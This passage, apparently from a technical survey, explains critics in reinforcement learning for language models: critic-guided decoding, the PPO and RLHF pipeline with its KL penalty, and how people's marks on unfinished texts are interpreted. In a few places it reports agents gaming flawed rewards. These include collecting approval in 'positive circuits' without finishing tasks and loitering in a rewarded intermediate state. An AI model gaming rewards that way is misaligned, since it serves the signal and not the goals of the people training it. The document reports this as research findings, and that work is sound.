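An action-value critic has much more to learn than a state-value critic. At each position, a sampled translation provides evidence about only one of the 50,000 words in Nguyen and colleagues' vocabulary. An action-value critic must estimate the values of the other 49,999 without direct evidence, and the actor's update uses those estimates. A state-value critic needs estimates only for prefixes that the actor has reached, and rare words barely affect V because it weights each word by its probability. A state-value critic is also smaller. Nguyen and colleagues' critic used 500 weights to turn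 500 internal numbers into an estimate, whereas an output layer with a separate Q for every word would need 25 million weights.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* instead argues that it is computationally intractable to find the highest Q among 128,000 tokens at every position. This overstates the difficulty, because a language model already computes a score for every token to produce its probabilities, and an output layer for Q can do the same with a similar amount of computation. The lack of evidence about untried tokens is the more serious obstacle.

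Today's critic is often a value head, a small output layer that predicts expected reward from the actor's internal computations (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Such a critic can still do most of the credit assignment, as in *Trust the Critic More* (2026), which sets λ to 0 for some problems. According to Yang and colleagues, methods that choose tokens directly by their values remain largely unexplored for language models.

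### Training on flawed ratings

Nguyen and colleagues also tested how well an actor-critic would cope with human raters, whose ratings they simulated by distorting each translation's BLEU score to resemble human judgments. With undistorted scores, one pass of training raised the average score on the rated sentences by 2.82 points out of 100 for German-English and 1.08 for Chinese-English. On unseen sentences, BLEU rose by 1.82 and 0.86. Supervised training on reference translations of the same rated sentences raised BLEU on the unseen sentences by 1.48 and 1.18, so a single number per translation was about as useful as a full reference. However, over 95% of the rated sentences had already appeared in the earlier supervised training, so their references provided less new information.

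They took the amount of disagreement between raters from human evaluations of 7,200 translations. A translation with an average rating of 50 out of 100 could easily receive anything from 20 to 80 from one person. The effects of the distortions on the rated sentences were:

| Flaw in the ratings | Simulated rating for a true score s | Effect on the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse scale | s rounded to one of g + 1 levels | None with six or more levels; still at least one point with only two |
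| Disagreement | A random draw from a normal distribution centered on s | None at 20% of the human variance; about 30% smaller at 100% |
| Harsh or generous raters | s raised to the power ρ | At most 10% smaller for most values of ρ; up to 35% smaller at ρ = 4 |

At ρ = 4 a score of 0.3 becomes 0.008, so most translations look almost equally worthless.

These results are encouraging, but the simulated flaws are of fairly mild kinds. Random disagreement leaves the average rating of each translation unchanged, so it adds noise but not bias to the gradient. Harshness changes the size of the ratings but never reverses the order of two translations. A rater who consistently preferred fluent but wrong translations would bias the gradient and reverse the order of some translations, and collecting more ratings from that person would not help.

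### Guiding a fixed actor

A critic can also influence text as the actor writes it, without any change to the actor's parameters. The usual method multiplies each token's probability by a factor that grows with its value, then rescales the results to add up to 1:

π′(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) · exp(βQ(s, a))

The number β sets the strength of the guidance. In the two-step problem with β = 5, the difference of 0.6 between the two values multiplies the odds of a sound first step by e³, or about 20, which raises its probability from 50% to 95%.

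Kim, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Critic-Guided Decoding for Controlled Text Generation*, used a state-value critic V and multiplied each possible next word's probability by V(next prefix) / V(current prefix). This factor is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 for a sound first step and 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 for a flawed one, so their probabilities change from 0.5 each to 0.8 and 0.2. These are the proportions of sound and flawed first steps among the actor's correct answers. With an exact critic and a reward of 0 or 1, the guided actor's outputs would have the same distribution as the original actor's successful outputs.

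A state-value critic has to evaluate a separate prefix for each candidate word, so Kim and colleagues adjusted only the ten most probable ones. When they guided GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, towards given topics, human raters judged 89% of the texts to be on topic, against 16% without guidance. FUDGE, an earlier method that guides with a classifier, scored 78%, but that figure comes from the FUDGE paper. In a direct comparison, raters found the critic-guided text more relevant 53% of the time and FUDGE's text 32%.

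In *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (2022), Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues trained a Q for every possible next token, using only a fixed collection of existing text. Their method, ILQL, adds β(Q − V) to the score that a second model uses to compute each token's probability. This is equivalent to the formula above, because V is the same for every possible next token and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

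In ILQL, Q estimates the reward that the best continuations in the data could achieve, not what the current actor would get. The ILQL paper illustrates the difference with film reviews. Most good examples begin "The movie was" and most bad ones "The movie wasn't", but the very best also begin "The movie wasn't". An actor guided by a critic that estimates average outcomes would avoid "wasn't" and miss them. ILQL avoids this problem by training V with a lopsided squared error that penalizes it more for falling below Q than for exceeding it. V therefore settles near the top of the range of Q in the data and supplies the training targets for Q. A further loss lowers Q for tokens that do not appear in the data.

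Snell and colleagues tested ILQL on dialogues in which a model asks questions about a hidden image and loses points for questions that lead to a yes or no. ILQL scored −5.57, a version that used average outcomes scored −5.91, and supervised training on the best dialogues scored −7.48. Without the penalty, the existing dialogues were already nearly optimal, and ILQL brought no improvement. Snell and colleagues also used the same Q and V to train a separate actor, giving more weight to tokens with high advantages. The actor scored −5.96 at best, and its results varied six times as much with the training settings. Here guidance was a more reliable use of the critic, although it required two models to generate text.

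The guidance formula has a flaw when Q describes the unguided actor, because guidance will continue after the current token. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, derive the correct value for an actor that should maximize reward minus η times a penalty for drifting from the original model:

Q*(s, a) = η ln E[exp(R/η) | s, a]

The expectation is over texts that the original actor completes. Q* replaces Q in the guidance formula, with β = 1/η. At β = 5, the odds of a sound first step in the two-step problem are about 4 to 1 instead of 20 to 1. A flawed first step is less harmful than it seems, because guidance at the second step would still lead to a correct answer 97% of the time. Using the ordinary Q therefore moves the actor further from the original model than the objective justifies.

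When a critic is used to train an actor, the values it must learn change whenever the actor does. In this formula, Q* depends only on the original actor, and Zhou and colleagues could learn it by ordinary supervised learning from finished texts, without bootstrapping. But guided text contains prefixes that the original actor would rarely write, and a critic trained only on the actor's own texts may misjudge them. They therefore let the guided actor write the beginning of each training text and the original actor complete it. An error in a guiding critic also directly affects the choice of the next token, whereas in training at λ = 1 the critic's errors cancel out of the average update.

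Zhou and colleagues used a critic with one billion parameters to guide a model with 70 billion. They also ran tests on a puzzle in which several paths lead away from a central point and the model has to write the one that ends at a given goal. A model trained to predict the next token picks the first step at random, so with d paths it succeeds 1/d of the time. REINFORCE never improved on this, while their critic and an earlier guidance method both raised the success rate to nearly 100%.

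For long chains of reasoning, choosing between blocks of text takes less computation than choosing between tokens. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter value model on 2.5 million solutions to mathematics problems. Their search extended each partial solution with two alternative blocks of 4,096 tokens, kept the one the value model scored higher, and chose the final answer by a vote weighted by the model's scores. The value model accounted for less than 1% of the computation. With a budget of 256 solutions per problem, a 1.5-billion-parameter actor averaged 45.7% on four competitions, against 39.7% for a simple majority vote. Using the value model only to weight the votes gave 43.2%, so more than half of the improvement came from judging finished solutions.

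The improvement over majority voting was also large, at 5.9 points, for an actor with 7 billion parameters, but it was only 1.4 points for an actor with 14 billion. On one of the four competitions, guidance lowered the larger actor's score from 67.0% to 59.6%. The value model had learned to predict how often the 1.5-billion-parameter actor would complete a solution correctly, so it may have rejected beginnings that a stronger actor could have completed correctly. The larger actors also had smaller budgets, so the comparison does not show whether this explanation is right.

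Hu and colleagues guided the choice of individual tokens and found that the guide has to be trained for unfinished text. Without guidance, a small Qwen3 model had a helpfulness score of 1.81. The score fell to −9.57 when a reward model for finished answers scored prefixes, and rose to 5.53 when a value model provided the guidance. They then applied guidance only where the actor was uncertain about the next token, and guiding between 20% and 80% of tokens gave the best balance of quality and computation. With 20% of tokens guided, strong base models matched or exceeded versions that their developers had extensively trained to follow instructions.

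The extra time matters because training needs the critic only once, whereas guidance runs it for every text. *FastGuide* (2026) measured this time in diffusion language models, which do not have to write from left to right. Guidance took 3.5 to 4.4 times as long as generating several answers without it and picking the best, and it improved the best answer by 0.6 to 1.0 reward points. Reusing earlier computations made guided generation 2.8 to 4.4 times faster, with a loss of at most 0.75 points.

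## Training a critic on a learned model of human preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the actor learns to write responses that score highly with a reward model trained on people's comparisons of responses. The critic also learns from those scores. Its training data contain no human judgments of unfinished texts, so it reflects human preferences only through the reward model.

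### Four models and a penalty

The standard arrangement goes back to Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), who trained GPT-2 to continue stories and summarize articles in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. It uses four models:

| Model | Output | Changes during reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Probability of each possible next token | Yes |
| Reference model | The same probabilities, from a frozen copy of the original actor | No |
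| Reward model | A score for a finished response | Usually not |
| Critic | The expected return from each prefix | Yes |

The reward model and the critic are usually language models with a new output layer that produces a single number. The reference model is needed because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to what people compared. The training program subtracts a penalty when the actor departs from the reference model:

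R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

The logarithm splits into one term per token, so each token has its own penalty, β log(π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ)). The penalty is positive when the actor gives the token a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative, making it a bonus, when the probability is lower. Averaged over the actor's choices, the penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the actor and the reference model. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is never negative.

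Ziegler and colleagues found that without this KL penalty, the actor wrote strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews positively. Removing the penalty raised the sentiment score from 0.60 to 0.84, but it also raised perplexity from 33.8 to 41.9. Perplexity is higher for text to which a language model assigns lower probability.

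The penalty keeps the text fluent but prevents few other failures. In Ziegler and colleagues' system, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward, while the penalty still kept the actor's output close to natural language. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so with the reward reversed, the actor learned to write such text whatever the prompt.

At common settings the penalty is also weaker than it looks. The policy that maximizes the penalized reward is

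π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β)

which is the formula for guiding a fixed actor, applied to whole responses. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) set β to 0.05 in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. At that setting, a one-point lead in score multiplies the odds of one response over another by e²⁰, or about 485 million. In practice, training usually ends long before the actor gets there. Ziegler and colleagues' actors were still well short of the optimum after two million responses in a test with simulated judgments.

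Some of their runs adjusted β by up to 2% at a time to hold the divergence at a chosen level. Most modern implementations keep β fixed, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Fixing β also simplifies training the critic, because every adjustment to β shifts the critic's target.

### One iteration of PPO

The actor begins each iteration by writing a batch of responses. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) used batches of 512 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper. The reward model scores each response, the reference model computes its own probabilities for the same tokens, and the critic estimates the value of every prefix.

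Suppose a response has three tokens and a score of 1.2, and β is 0.1. At λ = 1, the calculation is:

| Token | Actor's probability | Reference probability | Reward | Return | Critic's estimate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.04 | 1.11 | 0.80 | +0.31 |
| Second | 0.40 | 0.50 | +0.02 | 1.15 | 0.90 | +0.25 |
| Third | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.2 − 0.07 = 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.30 | −0.17 |

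The first two rewards consist only of the penalty or bonus, and the last also includes the score. The third token completes a response with a good score, but its advantage is negative because the critic's estimate was already 1.30.

The program then updates the actor. PPO compares each token's current probability with its probability when the actor wrote the batch:

ρₜ = π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

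and maximizes the average over tokens of

min(ρₜÂₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âₜ)

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. InstructGPT used ε = 0.2. The first token has a positive advantage, so the update raises its probability from 0.30, but the token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability exceeds 0.30 × 1.2 = 0.36. The third token has a negative advantage and stops contributing once its probability falls below 0.60 × 0.8 = 0.48. If an update moves a probability in the wrong direction, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the gradient can still correct the mistake. The gradients of other tokens can still push a probability past these bounds.

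At the first update every ratio is 1, so the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient. Clipping matters when the program makes several updates from one batch. Stiennon and colleagues went through each batch four times. Ouyang and colleagues went through each batch once, but split it into eight parts and updated the actor after each, so the actor had already changed by the second part.

The clip limits how much the actor changes from the version that generated the current batch. That version is replaced with each new batch, so many small permitted changes can add up to a large one. Only the KL penalty limits the total distance from the reference model.

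The critic's squared-error regression now uses returns that include the penalties. In the example, it moves the three estimates from 0.80, 0.90 and 1.30 towards 1.11, 1.15 and 1.13. When λ is below 1, programs often use the advantage plus the critic's old estimate as the target. At λ = 1, this sum equals the return. The actor then writes a new batch.

### What the critic learns

With no discount, the value that the critic learns to predict is

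V(sₜ) = E[r(x, y) − β Σₖ log(π(aₖ | sₖ) / π_ref(aₖ | sₖ)) | sₜ]

where the sum runs from the next token to the end of the response. In words, V is the reward model's expected score for the finished response, minus the penalties still to come, if the current actor completes the text. Penalties on earlier tokens do not count, because nothing the actor writes next can change them.

The critic is two steps away from human judgment. First, the reward model approximates people's choices between finished responses. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some labelers' comparisons, which predicted those labelers' preferences 72.4% of the time and other labelers' preferences 69.6% of the time. The labelers who supplied the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so a reward model predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler did. Second, the critic approximates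 the average of the reward model's scores over the responses that the actor might write, minus the penalties. Even a critic that estimated this average exactly would reproduce all the reward model's errors in it.

The reward model can also become less accurate at predicting human preferences as the actor trains. Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model agreed with labelers on 69.7% of comparisons between summaries from a supervised model, but on only 62.3% when the summaries came from an actor trained with reinforcement learning. Agreement among the labelers also fell, from 70.8% to 60.4%, so much of the decline probably occurred because the summaries were harder to tell apart.

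A reward model and a critic may have the same architecture, and even the same initial parameters, but they do different jobs:

| | Reward model | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A prompt and a finished response | A prompt and any part of a response |
| Training target | People's choices between responses | Returns of the actor's own responses, including penalties |
| Dependence on the actor | The score of a given text is the same whoever wrote it | The value of a given prefix changes with the actor |
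| Use after training | Ranking responses, choosing between models, training other actors | Usually none, unless it guides generation |

*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that the actor needs a stable objective, so the reward model stays fixed while the critic follows the actor.

Suppose two actors are asked for a poem about the sea, and each is equally likely to begin a sonnet or free verse. The reward model scores a well-made sonnet 2, a botched one −1, and the free verse 0.5. The stronger actor finishes 90% of its sonnets well, and the weaker one 10%. Ignoring penalties, the sonnet's opening lines have a value of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7 for the stronger actor and 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.7 for the weaker one.

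The value before either opening is 1.1 for the strong actor and −0.1 for the weak one, so beginning the sonnet has an advantage of +0.6 for the strong actor and −0.6 for the weak one. Training should therefore make sonnets more common for the strong actor and less common for the weak one, although the opening lines and the human preferences are identical. A reward model that received only these lines would give both actors the same score, which would be wrong for at least one of them.

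### How early systems built their critics

According to Stiennon and colleagues, the critic in Ziegler and colleagues' system shared the actor's network. The reward model had its own network. Ziegler and colleagues had tried to combine the reward model with the actor, but they had at most 60,000 human comparisons to train the reward model and two million responses to train the actor. Keeping the combined network good at both tasks required repeated passes through the comparisons, which led to overfitting. This reason for using separate networks does not apply to a critic, since every response that trains the actor also gives the critic a new example.

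Stiennon and colleagues gave the critic its own network, the same size as the actor, and initialized it with the reward model's parameters. They kept the networks separate so that the critic's updates wouldn't damage the actor's pretrained abilities early in training. In their ablation, a separate critic led to clearly higher reward than a shared one, though it used more memory. They also mention that only a separate critic can start from the reward model, so this better starting point may explain some of the improvement.

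Ouyang and colleagues also started the critic from the reward model, but they used a critic with six billion parameters for every actor, including one with 175 billion. They had found that training a reward model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable, which made it a poor starting point for a critic. A reward model and critic of that size would also have required much more compute, since the four models would have had 700 billion parameters in total instead of about 362 billion. In preliminary experiments, reward models with six billion parameters led to equally strong actors. Using the same reward model and initial critic throughout also made it easier to compare actors of different sizes. The paper reports no run without a critic, so it doesn't show how much the critic contributed.

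*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* credits InstructGPT with making it standard to initialize the critic from the reward model, although Stiennon and colleagues had done so two years earlier. *Tulu 3* (2024) did the same even for tasks where a program checks the answer. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a detailed reproduction of OpenAI's summarization work, argues that this initialization improves the actor's first updates. However, the reproduction also found that the reward model's output was negative at most tokens before the end of a response. The reward model was trained only on finished responses, so a critic initialized from it still has to learn the value of unfinished ones.

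For short responses, the critic's starting point may not matter much. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) compared several starting points and found that the choice affected numerical stability early in training but not whether PPO converged. Training did fail when the actor had not first learned from example responses. In long chains of reasoning, starting the critic from a reward model can do more harm, because the initial bias affects thousands of estimates.

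In RL4LMs, an open-source library, Ramamurthy and colleagues initialized the critic from a copy of the initial language model with a random final layer, rather than from a reward model. They tested the library on seven tasks, including summarization and translation, with models of 117 and 220 million parameters. Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning usually worked better than either alone. On two tasks where the initial model performed poorly, the KL penalty pulled the actor towards bad text, and the actor learned to repeat parts of the input. Using a supervised model as the reference for the penalty reduced the problem.

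They also found that training often diverged with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. Sampling text differently in training and testing produced high training rewards but poor test results, especially in translation.

One result seems to conflict with the usual advice not to discount rewards. On film reviews, changing the discount γ from 0.95 to 1 raised the sentiment score from 0.60 to 0.65 but also raised perplexity from 33.8 to 41.0. This is probably because discounting strengthened the KL penalty relative to the score. With 40 tokens still to write, γ = 0.95 shrinks the final score to about 13% of its size, while the current token's penalty keeps its full weight. A larger β might therefore have improved fluency in the same way without making the score count less for early tokens than for late ones.

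### Sharing a network with the actor

A separate critic still requires more memory, the disadvantage that Stiennon and colleagues identified. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) measured the difference for a robot controlled by a model that processes images and language. A critic with its own network earned about the same reward as one that shared the actor's, but training was 35% slower and used 83% more memory. In language model training, *CLaaS* (2026) also shared the network, adding only a small output layer for the critic to an actor with eight billion parameters.

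Sharing a network between the actor and the critic can fail when both update it. In *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2025), which trained small networks to control simulated bodies, performance collapsed in this case. Performance was about as good as with separate networks when the critic used the shared network's output but its gradients could not change that network. *ADAPT* (2026), which describes a navigation system, blocks the critic's gradients for the same reason, and adds that they are especially disruptive while the critic is still adjusting to the size of the returns.

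These results suggest that the damage Stiennon and colleagues feared comes from the critic's gradients rather than from shared computation. But most of this evidence comes from control tasks, and the robot study shows that sharing does not always reduce the reward.

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) connect the two models more closely in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*. They take the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solve it for the action value:

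Q(s, a) = β log(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) + V(s)

The actor's probabilities then give the differences in Q between tokens, and a critic on the same network estimates V. Fitting this Q to observed returns trains the actor and critic together, without a clipped objective. With a model of one billion parameters, the method matched PPO on the penalized reward using the same compute per update, and an AI judge preferred its responses more often. The shared network worked well here, perhaps because the actor and critic had a single objective.

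Another option is to estimate values from the actor without training it to produce them. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) used a linear regression to predict the average reward for a prompt from numbers the actor already computes while generating text. The prediction serves as the baseline. Some of these numbers depend on the response, so the actor generates two responses to each prompt, and the method computes each one's baseline from the other to avoid bias.

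With a four-billion-parameter actor, this method averaged 50.1% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.3% for PPO with a separate critic of the actor's size. When each response supplied its own baseline, the average fell to 40.7%. The difference from PPO is small, but the regression adds almost no computation. The method also scored higher on a broader set of tasks with two different actors.

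However, it gives every token in a response the same baseline, as a group average does. Choi and colleagues tested the method only with rewards from programs that checked answers, and they leave open whether it would work with the noisier scores of a model that judges responses.

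## What a person's judgment of an unfinished text measures

People can also judge a text before it is finished, for example by marking one sentence of an answer or one step of a proof. These marks give more detail than a score for the whole response. But a good mark may mean that the text is good so far (reward), that it will probably end well (value), or that its latest part improved on what the person expected (advantage). Treating one of these as another during training can teach the actor the wrong behavior.

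### Three meanings of one mark

Suppose an actor attempts a difficult proof and succeeds 10% of the time. In one attempt it opens with an odd substitution that is mathematically sound, and from that prefix it succeeds 30% of the time. Later in training, the actor has learned a conventional proof and succeeds 50% of the time overall, but still only 30% of the time after the odd substitution. The same step then gets these marks:

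| Meaning | Question the person answers | Mark early in training | Mark later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Is the step sound? | 1 | 1 |
| Value | How likely is this attempt to succeed? | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Advantage | How much did the step change the chance of success? | +0.2 | −0.2 |

Someone who only checks the mathematics gives the step full marks both early and late in training, while someone who predicts the outcome gives it a low mark each time. Someone who compares it with the actor's usual attempts at that point praises it early and criticizes it later.

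A person may also judge a prefix by how well an ideal writer, rather than the current actor, could complete it. Let V* be the value of a prefix when the best possible actor completes it. The regret of a step is the expected return lost by taking it, assuming that actor writes the rest. For a step without its own reward, this is V*(sₜ) − V*(sₜ₊₁). An expert could finish the proof with or without the substitution, so V* is 1 before and after it, and the regret is 0. Regret is the negative of the ideal actor's advantage, so it stays the same throughout training.

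In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) notes that a step's credit depends on which alternative it is compared with and on who continues the text. "Credit" is therefore not a single quantity unless both are specified.

### Marks given while an agent learns

The earliest evidence on what people mean by their judgments comes from experiments in which a trainer watches an agent act and signals approval or disapproval. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, which learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the trainer's mark for action a in state s. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted mark, without adding up future marks, because an attentive trainer has presumably already considered the action's long-term effects. TAMER therefore treats a mark much like an action value.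 In two test tasks, agents with human trainers learned a good policy in fewer attempts than agents that learned on their own.

Treating the marks as ordinary rewards works less well. People tend to give more positive marks than negative ones. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found that when the agent gives future marks nearly full weight, this bias creates "positive circuits" in which the agent can collect approval indefinitely without completing the task.

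TAMER assumes that the mark for an action does not depend on how the agent currently behaves. Knox and Stone already suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, but they had not tested this. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, did. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. Participants learned beforehand that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and watched it behave accordingly in two rounds. In the third round every dog took the same "alright" route, which avoided the forbidden cells but was longer than necessary. Participants marked each move on a scale from −50 to 50. For the first move of the third round, the marks were:

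| Dog's earlier behavior | Mean mark | Median mark | Expected if marks mean advantage | Expected if marks mean regret, sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | Positive | Negative |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | About zero | Negative |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | Negative | Negative |

Trainers of bad dogs praised the same move that other trainers criticized, so the marks did depend on the learner's behavior. But the marks don't match the advantage exactly, because dogs that repeated their usual behavior received the lowest marks even though they did no worse than expected. Participants may have judged the dog against both its past behavior and the route they wanted. Telling them in advance how good the dog was may also have encouraged the comparison with its past behavior.

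MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on the advantage reading. The person's mark fₜ takes the place of the critic's advantage estimate:

change in parameters = α fₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where α is the learning rate. If the marks equal the advantage, the method converges to a local optimum. It also converges if they equal Q, since the two differ only by a baseline.

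The advantage also explains some habits of animal trainers. As an actor becomes certain to choose action a, V approaches Q(s, a) and the advantage of a falls to zero, so a trainer should gradually stop praising a mastered action. The trainer should praise a mediocre action while the actor usually does something worse, and criticize it once the actor usually does something better.

In a demonstration, a wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds learned five behaviors with COACH, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, it learned three but failed at the two that the trainer built up from simpler behaviors, partly because TAMER tended to forget. After many rapid rewards for staying still, one more reward lowered TAMER's estimate for that action, and the robot moved. Under COACH, any positive feedback strengthens the action. The trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately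 used the strategies that suit COACH, so the comparison is weak evidence of how ordinary users would fare.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to Deep COACH, which learns from raw images in Minecraft. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues found that COACH can learn suboptimal behavior whether the marks express reward, advantage or the policy the trainer wants. They proved that a modified version converges for all three.

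None of these experiments used text, and the result may not carry over to it. A dog trainer watches the same learner repeatedly, but someone who labels a single solution to a mathematics problem usually doesn't know how often the actor solves that problem, and so has no basis for judging whether a step is better than usual.

### Preferences between unfinished sequences

People can also compare two partial sequences of actions. The usual model of such choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to a score for each sequence. Researchers disagree about the score:

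| Model | Score of a partial sequence |
|---|---|
| Partial return | Rewards received so far |
| Regret | Rewards so far + V* at the end − V* at the start |
| Bootstrapped return | Rewards so far + the person's own estimate of future reward |

The regret score in the table is the negative of regret, in the form used when each action has only one possible outcome, as in text generation. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed this model in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) because partial return seems to ignore where a sequence is heading. In one of their examples, one car is speeding towards a wall but has not yet hit it, while another scrapes the wall as it escapes a crash. Partial return favors the first car because only the second has incurred a penalty.

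In a test of the models, people learned to steer a delivery van across a grid with known rewards, such as +50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep. Fifty participants who passed checks of understanding and attention gave 1,812 preferences between short routes. The regret model predicted these preferences better than the partial return model, but neither predicted individual choices well. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. At those losses, the typical probability given to the observed choice is about 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively.

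The difference mattered more when Knox and colleagues learned reward functions from the preferences. With roughly 18 to 90 preferences to train on, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model did, and with larger sets both succeeded. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the partial return model. Without those comparisons, it performed worse than random driving.

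Partial return also has a theoretical defect that matters for text. Adding a constant to the reward for every step changes the scores of two equally long sequences by the same amount, so the constant cannot be inferred from preferences between them. But the constant can change whether the best policy finishes quickly or continues for as long as possible. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited preferences generated by regret are enough to identify the best policies.

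When a text is rewarded only at the end, every unfinished version has earned zero, so the partial-return model predicts that people will be indifferent between them. The other two models compare expected outcomes. If both versions continue the same prefix, the prefix's value cancels when one advantage is subtracted from the other. Suppose the actor could restate the theorem, which leaves its chance of success at 10%, or make the odd substitution, which raises it to 30%. The difference is 0.2 whether the person compares values (0.3 and 0.1) or advantages (+0.2 and 0). Comparing continuations of the same prefix therefore avoids the confusion between value and advantage, although annotators may still disagree about who will complete the text.

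Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that the regret model assumes people know the best way to continue. Suppose an annotator wrongly believes that the odd substitution leads nowhere and prefers the restatement. A learner that assumes the annotator's beliefs are correct will conclude that the annotator dislikes the substitution for its own sake. A learner that uses the bootstrapped return can instead attribute the choice to a mistaken forecast. Marklund and Van Roy proved that, under two assumptions about how people's preferences fit together, a reward function fitted to their choices using the bootstrapped return expresses their actual goals even if their forecasts are wrong. But when unfinished texts earn no reward, choices between them reveal only the forecasts. The learner would also need judgments of finished texts to find out what the annotator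 wants.

People's interpretation also depends somewhat on the question they are asked. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) reused the delivery task in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, asking some participants "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and others "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Compared with asking which path they preferred, the first question moved choices slightly towards partial return. The second had no significant effect on agreement with regret. Each group had only nine people.

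Explicit training had larger effects. Groups of ten participants learned to calculate one of the two scores, and their choices then followed it more closely. When they moved to a new task, training in partial return still had an effect but training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret was tiring. On the new task, untrained participants' choices nevertheless fit the regret model better than trained participants' choices fit partial return, which suggests that people judge prospects without being taught to.

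### Mistaking a value or an advantage for a reward

If people judge prospects but the training program uses their judgments as rewards, the damage depends on what the judgments express. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a case where treating value as reward produces the worst possible policy. An agent waits in an ordinary state, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a reward of M, and returns to the ordinary state. It can also stay in the intermediate state and receive −1 at every step.

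Suppose M is 100 and the agent waits about 100 steps before each attempt. Repeatedly pursuing the goal then averages about 0.97 per step. If a person marks the intermediate state +5 because it leads to the goal, the agent gets 5 per step in marks by staying there and about 1.03 by pursuing the goal. It therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 at every step. Marklund and colleagues point to a similar failure in the game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent with a learned reward remained at the top of a ladder on the way to a key. An actor that gets a bonus for every promising but needless sentence fails in the same way.

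An optimal advantage is much safer to use as a reward, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023). The best actions in each state have an optimal advantage of 0, and all others have a negative one. No policy can earn more than 0 in total, and only policies that always choose a best action earn 0, so the best policies are unchanged. Using this advantage as a reward is equivalent to potential-based shaping with V* as the potential.

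This guarantee fails when the learned advantages are slightly wrong. A small positive error at every step rewards the agent for never finishing, while a negative error rewards it for finishing too early. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 simulations on small grids to compare maximizing the total learned advantage with choosing the action with the highest learned advantage. Performance differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of them the bias for or against finishing predicted which method would do better. Adding examples of finished sequences that continue to earn zero reduced the bias but did not remove it. The simulated preferences followed the regret model exactly, so real preferences could cause further errors.

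Knox and colleagues also reinterpret the training of chat models by treating each complete response as one action in a conversation. They suggest that people's comparisons reveal each response's optimal advantage, which includes its effect on later turns. This would explain why developers can maximize the score of one response at a time and ignore the rest of the conversation. However, both interpretations lead to the same program, so the success of these chat models doesn't show which is right. Knox and colleagues did not repeat the grid experiments with language models.

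### Labels for parts of a text

So far, large collections of labels for text have mostly recorded judgments of quality. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had annotators mark errors in long answers to questions. The errors were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent passages, claims that were wrong or that the source documents did not support, and missing information.

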